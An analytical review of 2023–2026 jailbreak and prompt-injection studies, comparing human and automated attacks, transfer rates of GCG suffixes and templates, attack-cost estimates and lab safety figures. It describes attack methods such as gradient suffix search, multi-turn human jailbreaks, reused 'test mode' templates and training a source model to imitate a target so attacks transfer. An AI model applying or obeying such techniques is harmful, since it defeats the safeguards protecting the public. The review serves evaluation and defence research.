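
### People against defended models

In 2024 Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study by Li, Han and colleagues that is often cited as evidence that human attackers are effective. Experienced testers used a chat window and 240 HarmBench requests to attack four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defense (RR, CYGNET, LAT or DERTA). RR and CYGNET interfere with the model's internal activity when harmful content begins to form. LAT applies adversarial training to that internal activity, and DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful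 answer. Unlike R2D2, none of the four was trained against one particular attack.

The study compared the testers with six automated attacks that each send a single message for the final answer:

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in conversation | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| At least one of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0% |
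| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% |

The automated-attack figures for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. Li and colleagues summarise their finding as human success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attacks. People exceeded 70% on three of the four defences, but on DERTA, GCG alone reached 35% in the study's own tests.

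The study also produced a public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, about five per conversation. Li and colleagues removed the models' answers and the most sensitive conversations before releasing it.

People had a higher success rate than the automated attacks against every defence, by more than 40 percentage points on three of them. The ranking of the defences also changed. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke CYGNET more often than RR. A developer choosing between the two on GCG and PAIR scores might have picked the one weaker against people.

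It is much harder to say why people did better, because they differed from the programs in several ways at once. The testers were human, they could hold a conversation, and they had more chances to adjust. The study covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate the first two differences:

| | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Not tested separately | 52% to 88% |
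| Program | 0% to 68%, counting any of six attacks | Not tested |

Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available. They also never limited people to one message. People succeeded on 71% of requests on average, and about 92% of their successful conversations took more than one turn, so they succeeded with a single message on only about 6% of requests. That figure is a minimum for what people could do with one message, because testers who expect a conversation have little reason to put their best attempt into the opening message. These results suggest that the conversation mattered a great deal, but they don't show whether a program holding the same conversation would have done as well.

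The number of attempts was also unequal. Up to three people could each work on a request for up to 30 minutes, send unlimited prompts and switch between three temperature settings. Their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings, and GCG sent only its finished prompt for a final answer. On Crucible, scripts did better than people and made far more attempts, so persistence may matter more than whether the attacker is human.

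Some of the differences put the human testers at a disadvantage. GCG and AutoPrompt had the model's weights, while the testers had only the chat window. Human attacks also had to pass a stricter check. After a human reviewer approved them, GPT-4o rejected another 6% to 12%, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human testing is superior.

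To separate these effects, a test would need to fill all four cells of the table, collect the same number of answers from the target in each cell, and record the time and computation used. It would also need to run with and without the filters that a real service uses, because Li and colleagues did not add a perplexity filter or a guard model to any of the four defences.

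## Whether attacks carry over to deployed models

Gradient search threatens a commercial model with private weights only if suffixes developed on open models also work on that model. Hand-crafted attacks depend less on this transfer, but people also reuse prompts written for other models.

### Calculating a transfer rate

A transfer rate is the share of attacks developed on a source model that also work on a target model. Some studies count every request in the denominator, and others count only the requests where the attack worked on the source. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the attack works on the source for request $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $b_i$ be the same for the target. The two rates are

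$$\text{overall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i, \qquad \text{conditional} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

These invented results for two attacks on 100 requests show how far apart they can be:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the source | 40 | 80 |
| Works on both models | 20 | 28 |
| Fails on the source but works on the target | 6 | 1 |
| Overall transfer rate | 26% | 29% |
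| Conditional transfer rate | 50% | 35% |

Attack B breaks the target on more requests, but A has the higher conditional rate because it worked on fewer requests on the source model. The overall rate better measures the danger to the target. The conditional rate helps show whether a search has found something specific to the source model. Chao and colleagues' GCG suffixes had a conditional rate of 57% on GPT-3.5 and an overall rate of about 32%.

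Either rate needs to be compared with the success rate of plain requests. If plain requests already succeed on 10 of the 100, attack A has added about 16 successes, because the other 10 would probably have happened without it.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, set a stricter condition on the source model and a looser one on the target. They collect ten answers to each prompt from each model and score every answer from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT rubric. They keep only prompts whose average score on the source reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, and take the highest of the ten scores on the target. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer therefore scores 1 if the answers come from the target, but averages 0.1 and is excluded if they come from the source.

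People mostly share templates that have already worked on some model, so a template's transfer rate is in effect conditional on that earlier success. An overall rate for GCG has no such condition, so comparing the two is unfair.

### The 2023 results

The best-known transfer test comes from the paper that introduced GCG. The researchers optimised suffixes on Vicuna, and in one case also on Guanaco, another open chat model, using 25 requests. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 other requests. They counted an answer as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request, and deciding this sometimes took human judgement.

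| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written instruction to begin agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four prompts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

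People tend to quote the last row, which allows the most attempts. The four prompts used three suffixes and a longer one made by joining them. PaLM 2 also gave eight answers to each prompt, so its 66.0% can reflect up to 32 answers per request. The other models gave one answer per prompt, at settings meant to produce the same answer every time.

Even so, a single suffix did far better than a plain request on four of the five models. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and got nearly all of them to work. The researchers did not repeat this mix of human and automated effort systematically on the other models.

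In 2024, JailbreakBench reported a 4% success rate for suffixes transferred from Vicuna to a GPT-4 model, down from 34.5% in the earlier results. The suffixes, requests and judge were also different, so the drop can't all be credited to a safer model.

A claim that circulated again in 2026 probably comes from the 2023 experiments. The summary of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview of 24 September 2026, refers to jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It doesn't name a study, but the guest was Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan and a co-author of the GCG paper, which describes this kind of transfer. If that paper is the source, the claim is about gradient-based attacks on the frontier systems of 2023, including Claude 2, which resisted them almost completely.

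### A test on newer models

The most detailed recent evidence concerns prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested GCG and TAP (the model-written attack that branches and prunes) on agents, meaning models that can use tools such as email and bank transfers. They used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, so no judge has to interpret an answer.

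A successful injection differs from a successful jailbreak. The attacker has to divert the agent from its user's task and get it to use the right tool with the right details, but the action itself, such as sending an ordinary email, may be one the model would perform if its user asked. The study is therefore indirect evidence about jailbreaks, although the search methods are the same.

Hofer and colleagues tested GCG and TAP on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. GCG ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 loss evaluations, and placed 15 tokens on each side of the attacker's instruction. TAP used GPT-5 to write its injections. They ran each attack four times with different seeds and tried each resulting injection six times. A universal injection had to work across many tasks.

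| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | under 1%, transferred | 1.5 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1%, transferred | 21.9 |

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both attacks were run directly against the model, and TAP succeeded nearly twice as often as GCG. The gap depends on which model writes TAP's injections. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, universal TAP fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's 24.1%, while single-task TAP still led with 36.6%. The result therefore favours TAP when a strong model writes the injections, but model-written injections do not always beat gradient search.

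GCG may also have gained little from its gradients here. On two of the four groups of tasks, a version that proposed replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the standard version. Hofer and colleagues take this as a sign that the search landscape is too irregular for gradients to guide the search well.

In the GPT-5 column, the two methods had different access to the target. TAP could send injections to GPT-5 and revise them based on the results, whereas the GCG injections were generated on small open models and not adapted to GPT-5. The gap between 4.7% and under 1% therefore reflects TAP's ability to query the target as well as any difference between the methods.

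In their main transfer test, Hofer and colleagues tried GCG injections developed on Qwen3-4B on seven other models without changing them. They chose 20 task combinations where the attack had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. This selection raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B itself from 23.0% to 61.3% for single-task injections and from 24.1% to 47.5% for universal ones.

| Model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
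|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The figures are success rates on each target model. They are easy to misread as the share of the original success rate that survived, because Hofer and colleagues write that transfer within the Qwen family "retains" 24% to 36%. That share, found by dividing the target rate by the source rate, is 40% for single-task injections on Qwen3-32B and 76% for universal ones. The universal injections succeeded less often on the source model but lost less when transferred.

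Some of the success within the Qwen family may come from the attacker's instruction, which every injection contained in plain words, rather than from the tokens GCG found. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, but hardly ever in the other two groups. Running the same baseline on the larger Qwen models would show how much the GCG tokens added there.

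Model size doesn't seem to be the main barrier to transfer, since the injections worked fairly often on a Qwen model with about 60 times as many parameters as the source model. Hofer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the model family. That fits the data, but all the targets outside the Qwen family were commercial models, whose developers may have trained them specifically to resist prompt injection. Testing a less protected open model from another developer would have helped to separate the effect of model family from the effect of better defences.

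The higher figure for Gemini, 7.7%, also comes from only four universal injections, one from each search, so a single lucky one could account for much of it. All the injections were optimised on one source model, and Hofer and colleagues note that using several at once might have improved transfer.

According to the abstract, attacks optimised on smaller open models do not transfer to frontier models like GPT-5. The experiment supports this for GCG. It did not test whether TAP injections transfer, so it doesn't show whether readable text would have transferred more often.

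### Claims of better transfer

Several newer methods report much higher rates than these. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, modify what the GCG search tries to achieve. *TAO-Attack* changes both the loss and the choice of tokens. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, train a small model on successful GCG suffixes and have it produce new ones. All three tested jailbreaks on commercial models:

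| Attack | Source models | Prompts tried per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Other commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided attack of Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 72.2% | GPT-4: 13.5% |
| Guided attack of Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 1 | 80.2% | GPT-4: 16.7% |
| TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | 1 | 82% | GPT-4 Turbo: 8%; Gemini 1.5 Flash: 6%; Gemini 2 Flash: 4% |
| SALSA | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 99% | GPT-4o: 45% |

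GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only commercial model on which all of the attacks work well. The newest target is Gemini 2 Flash, which Google released around the start of 2025. Two of the studies also attacked open models from 2023 and 2024. None of the studies tested models of the same generation as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results don't conflict with the near-zero success rates on those two models.

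Yang and colleagues report the largest average improvement. They optimised one text on 20 HarmBench requests, tested it on 200 using the HarmBench classifier, and repeated the process three times. With Llama 3 8B as the source, their method achieved an average attack success rate of 50.3% across seven target models, compared with 18.4% for a lightly adapted GCG. Much of the increase came from weakly defended open models. The rate rose from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna and from 31.5% to 87.5% on Qwen2, but only from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4.

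The new attack was also much stronger on its own source model, where success rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. Dividing the average target rate by the source rate gives 58% before the change and 59% after it, so the attack seems to have improved by about the same proportion on the source model as on the targets on average. But with Llama 2 as the source, the ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which suggests better transfer. The ratio is only a rough guide, since the adapted GCG text succeeded 46.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, more often than on the Llama 3 model it was optimised for.

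Most of the gain seems to come from a readable instruction. The new method adds an instruction to the prompt that gives the desired opening of the response, and it stops penalising small differences in the later words of that opening. In the Llama 3 test, adding the instruction alone raised the average to 44.8%, while relaxing the loss alone lowered it to 14.1%. Wei and colleagues' earlier hand-written attacks made a similar request for an agreeable opening. The guided attack is therefore closer to a hybrid of hand-written and gradient-based attacks than to plain GCG, and its score is weak evidence that suffixes transfer well by themselves.

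*TAO-Attack* optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on a set that included them, which somewhat inflates the figures. It scored 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a large improvement on GCG's 30% in the same test. On the other three models, GCG scored 0% to 4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 50 requests, in which case the lead on GPT-4 Turbo is four successes against none. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight.

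SALSA's 45% on GPT-4o is the highest rate on any of the stronger targets, but each request had 100 different suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam show how much this matters on Llama 2 13B:

| Suffixes per request | Success on Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 25 | 73% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 96% |

If every suffix had an independent 5% chance of success on every request, at least one of 25 would succeed 72% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. GCG's single suffix succeeded 22% of the time on this model, over four times the rate of a single SALSA suffix. SALSA's advantage is that it can produce 100 suffixes in a fraction of a second, but this helps an attacker only if the target's provider tolerates 100 attempts.

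On GPT-4o, a 0.6% chance of success per suffix would produce a 45% success rate over 100 attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless answers would produce the same rate, even if none of the answers was harmful. Rajput and Subramanyam compare SALSA with another suffix generator, which scored 1% or 22% with the same number of attempts, depending on its source models. The same judge scored both generators, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain SALSA's lead. But the comparison doesn't show how often 100 repeats of the plain request would have succeeded.

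Success on open models also predicts transfer poorly. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) places the searched tokens throughout the prompt instead of at the end, and reports success rates 14% higher than other GCG-based methods. Those were direct attacks on open models, so the gain is not evidence about commercial ones. TAO-Attack and the earlier I-GCG both reached 100% success when attacking Vicuna directly, but their universal suffixes from Vicuna scored 82% and 30%, respectively, on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

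### Transfer of readable attacks

Templates can carry over completely between models from the same developer. In *Security Stress Test*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its official API. The model refused every plain request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried a template that someone had published on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The template, which is written as if the model were in an unrestricted test mode, succeeded unchanged on 100% of the requests. Reusing it took about 15 minutes.

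In the MLCommons benchmark, the same model gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The two findings are compatible because MLCommons averages over many attacks. One template that works every time can have little effect on that average, even though it is all someone needs to misuse the model.

The DeepSeek result is weak evidence about transfer between developers, because V4-Pro succeeded V3.2 and may have inherited much of its safety training. The fair comparison is with GCG's 22% to 36% within the Qwen family. The template looks far better, but Struppek and colleagues started from a prompt already known to work on V3.2. They don't report how many requests they tested, how many attempts they made at each or how they judged the results. They also had no suffix optimised on V3.2 to compare with the template.

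Readable prompts also often fail when reused word for word on another developer's model. The popular shared prompt that Wei and colleagues tested often worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3, and the template that Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo had no success when used alone on three Llama models. Hofer and colleagues also cite a public prompt injection competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. Contestants in such competitions can write in plain language, so unreadable text is probably not the only reason that attacks fail to transfer. Calculating a failure rate from this competition would require the total number of attempted transfers.

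The TAP injections suggest one reason wording fails to carry over. Qwen3-4B often followed text that claimed special authority or announced an override, sometimes on TAP's first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such commands. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal parts of the document it was reading, or presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. An attacker who developed injections only on Qwen3-4B could have settled on the kind that GPT-5 mostly ignored.

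*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* reports that human strategies transfer well. This may be because a person can keep the idea behind a readable prompt and rewrite the details for another model, even where the exact wording fails. Most GCG suffixes have no obvious idea to preserve, so testers usually send them unchanged. A study that allows rewriting for one type of attack but not the other measures adaptation as well as transfer.

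### Why some attacks transfer

A search may overfit by exploiting quirks that only the source models have. In the 2023 experiments, the suffixes' success on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models kept declining slightly. This is a typical sign of overfitting. The suffix with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one to send. An attacker could instead choose among the suffixes by testing them on an open model that wasn't used in the search.

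If overfitting is the problem, searching on several models at once should help, because a suffix can't rely on the quirks of one. The evidence mostly supports this. In 2023, searching on Guanaco as well as Vicuna raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. For the suffix generator that Rajput and Subramanyam used as their baseline, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 22% when suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco were added to the Llama 2 suffixes in its training data.

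*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes a test of whether soft prompts transfer between models. Soft prompts are lists of numbers fed straight into a model in place of words. The researchers optimised 80 soft prompts on one model and fed them to others whose internal vectors had the same length. Even those that worked well on the original model seemed to do nothing on the others. Text attacks transfer more often, perhaps because every model has learned to interpret the same words.

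Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers who introduced GCG suggested that this made Vicuna an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5, and that suffixes developed on Vicuna might transfer less well to unrelated models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more general version of this idea from research on image classifiers, where different models tend to learn similar fragile features and are therefore vulnerable to the same attacks.

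High success on GPT-3.5 doesn't establish the link to Vicuna. The guided attack reached 72% and 80% on GPT-3.5 when transferred from Llama models, and SALSA reached 99% without any suffixes from Vicuna. GPT-3.5 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. The 2023 team proposed a better test: training open models on the outputs of other commercial systems and seeing whether attacks on those systems improved.

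**Shared representations.** Angell and colleagues ran a version of that test on open models. They first measured how similarly 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of all these pairings for two models, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

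A value of 1 means the models agree on every neighbour. If they agree on half, the value is 50/150, or 0.33.

They then applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and checked whether a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. It predicted success well for every pair of very similar models. For less similar pairs, the prediction ranged from poor to good, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These are correlations, and similar models often also share a developer and training data.

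In the second stage, Angell and colleagues increased the similarity directly by training a source model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target in all three pairs of models, both for the fixed set of strategies and for new GCG suffixes.

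The experiment shows that training a source model to imitate a target's harmless answers can make attacks transfer better. This training gave the source both data from the target and more similar representations, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The rise in transfer also didn't closely follow the rise in similarity, which levelled off early in training. Training the source on a third model's answers would be a useful control. All the targets were open models without external filters, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could improve transfer with a commercial model's answers.

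The failure of soft prompts to transfer is compatible with models having shared representations. The similarity measure depends only on which prompts lie near each other, so it would stay the same if one model's whole internal space were rotated. A soft prompt is written in one model's internal numbers and depends on their exact values, so the same rotation would ruin it.

### Comparing the two families on the same targets

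None of these studies tests gradient-based and hand-crafted attacks developed elsewhere against the same current commercial models with equal attempts. JailbreakBench comes closest, since it allowed both kinds of attack one final answer per request, but its targets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old. Its transferred suffixes beat the AIM template on both models. However, AIM was a single famous template that OpenAI had plenty of time to counter, while the suffixes were new and tailored to each request. The 2023 GCG experiments included a hand-written instruction, which scored 13.1% on GPT-4 against 34.5% for the better of two suffixes, but one short instruction is not a good test of what a skilled attacker could do.

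A fairer test would have people write prompts against the same open models that the search uses, and would record the budget for each side. The testers would fix both sets of prompts before sending any to the commercial targets, and would send plain requests the same number of times. They would also need many requests, because success rates on recent models are so low. If each attack were tested on separate requests, the test would need about 600 per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 5%.

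## What direct tests of deployed models use and find

Several organisations tested current commercial models in 2026, mostly with prompts written by people or language models. Evaluators did not need the models' weights to test suffixes, since they could have used ones developed on open models, but the most detailed of these tests did not include any. The results are therefore good evidence of how deployed safeguards handle templates and conversations, but not of how they handle suffixes.

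### The price of a reusable jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated for FAR.AI how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four commercial models. FAR.AI published the results in July as *AI Security Leaderboard*.

Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Each attack uses one of 23 core strategies to carry the harmful request, for instance inside an unfinished document, and can add parts such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. They rewrote public prompts instead of copying them, because providers patch widely shared wording. The finished attacks are templates, because each can be filled with any request and none adapts to the target's answers.

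A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer picked another 500. The test set had 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

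| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | $278 | $58 |

The conditions were nearly identical, but the researchers first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the other two models at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain why the first two resisted the attacks.

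Human experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random combinations, but more effectively, since the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five areas. Both sets used the same hand-written parts, so the gap shows the value of choosing templates well and is not evidence about gradient search.

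The judge combined GPT-5.4-mini's scores for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details in the answer. On 600 human-labelled answers, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. False positives that rare can't explain a 75% success rate, so the universal jailbreaks are almost certainly real.

The judge's misses are a bigger problem. In biology it missed 33% of the successes, and at that rate an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail to qualify. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. The difference may reflect a real improvement, but the judge could also have missed some successes.

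FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok 4.5. It says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area, but the technical report required success in only one area.

### What a cost measure adds

An attack success rate stops being informative when every model eventually breaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had broken every system it tested, so a per-system success rate would be 100%. The time needed still varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and for some models the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

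Cost also reflects the fact that an attacker needs only one template that works, as on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a random search, the expected cost is roughly

$$\frac{\text{cost of testing one combination}}{\text{share of combinations that are universal}}.$$

On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was universal, so the $58 estimate works out to a little under $4 per combination tested. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, one in 56 was universal, and each combination tested cost about $5. These costs are approximate because the published estimates also correct for redundant jailbreaks.

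The formula also shows a weakness of the measure, which is that a model can look more secure in dollars partly because its provider charges more. Tests of 1,000 combinations on Claude Fable 5 found no universal jailbreaks, so the upper limit of a 95% Wilson interval for their rate is nearly 0.4%. The counts alone therefore show that universal jailbreaks are at least 16 times rarer on Claude Fable 5 than on Grok 4.5, while the gap in cost is about 240-fold. The rest of the gap probably comes from the statistical corrections or from the cost of testing each combination, which would be higher on a more expensive API. However, Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost did not change the ranking of models.

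The estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the work of collecting and rewriting the building blocks, much as other studies exclude the work of drafting a template. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so an attacker spending $58 would get detailed answers that may or may not be useful to a criminal.

Developers are also looking for measures beyond the success rate, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks the way security engineers rate software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the ratings would cover how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. These ratings would suit comparisons between attack families, since a template anyone can paste in and an expert's hour-long conversation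 might have the same success rate but pose very different risks.

### Whether the model or the filter refused

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. For closed models, these techniques have to work through an API, which rules out a gradient search on the target. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions, so the current index is best read as a test of basic resistance.

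The score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. Including harmless requests prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first. The harmful requests concern harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids the mild questions that inflated success rates in JailbreakRadar.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A motivated attacker would face the same conditions, but a gap between open and closed models may come from filters rather than training. It is therefore useful that Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals that the model writes from refusals by the API, which can block a request before the model answers or cut an answer off.

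A developer can more reliably separate a model's own refusals from the effect of its filters by switching the filters off. OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every variant with full production safeguards refused the requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening. An early variant with the system-level classifiers off rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all.

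Someone testing only the production version would have seen a perfect record before and after the fix. A low success rate for one family of attacks on a commercial model may likewise depend on a filter that the developer could change at any time.

### Rates per attempt from public competitions

Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and uses them to test new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes two benchmarks of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, with both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. It gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. These are the rates for the newest models:

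| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Low success rates per attempt can still add up. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Gray Swan's latest competition ran from 16 to 27 November. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on its fifth message is one break in five attempts. This makes the rate for multi-turn attacks lower than it would be if each conversation counted as one attempt.

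Success was also concentrated, with only 26% of participants breaking any model and those who did averaging about 133 breaks each. Either skill varies a lot or people reused prompts that worked. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages in 12 days, which suggests that some used scripts or had language models write their messages. The competition results therefore can't all count as hand-crafted attacks, and we can't tell from the totals whether anyone pasted in a suffix.

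People can also succeed with very few attempts. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chatbots refused at first but later gave the testers information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate. These testers could adapt their messages after a refusal, whereas any follow-up message in FAR.AI's attacks was fixed in advance.

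### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures on how success grows with the number of attempts, though they concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. VentureBeat compared results from the system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026:

| Setting | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |
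| Graphical interface with extended thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface with extended thinking, with safeguards | – | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an equal and independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would succeed in practically every scenario within 200 attempts. They failed in about a fifth of scenarios, so some must be much harder to attack than others. The same model also resisted every attack in one setting but often failed in another, which a single overall success rate would not show.

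A more recent figure comes from the June card for Claude Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injection attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. This could be the share of single attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. If it is the share of single attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 56%.

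An adaptive attacker revises its attempts based on earlier results. A person, a language model or a gradient search could do that, so the term doesn't tell us whether these attacks are gradient-based or hand-crafted. Anthropic also uses outside tests. It reports that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

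Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 summarizes jailbreak results by severity instead of by rate. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and acknowledges that the filters still block some harmless uses.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions using difficult requests from real users and from human red-teaming. In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI says intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve GPT-5.6's defences. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

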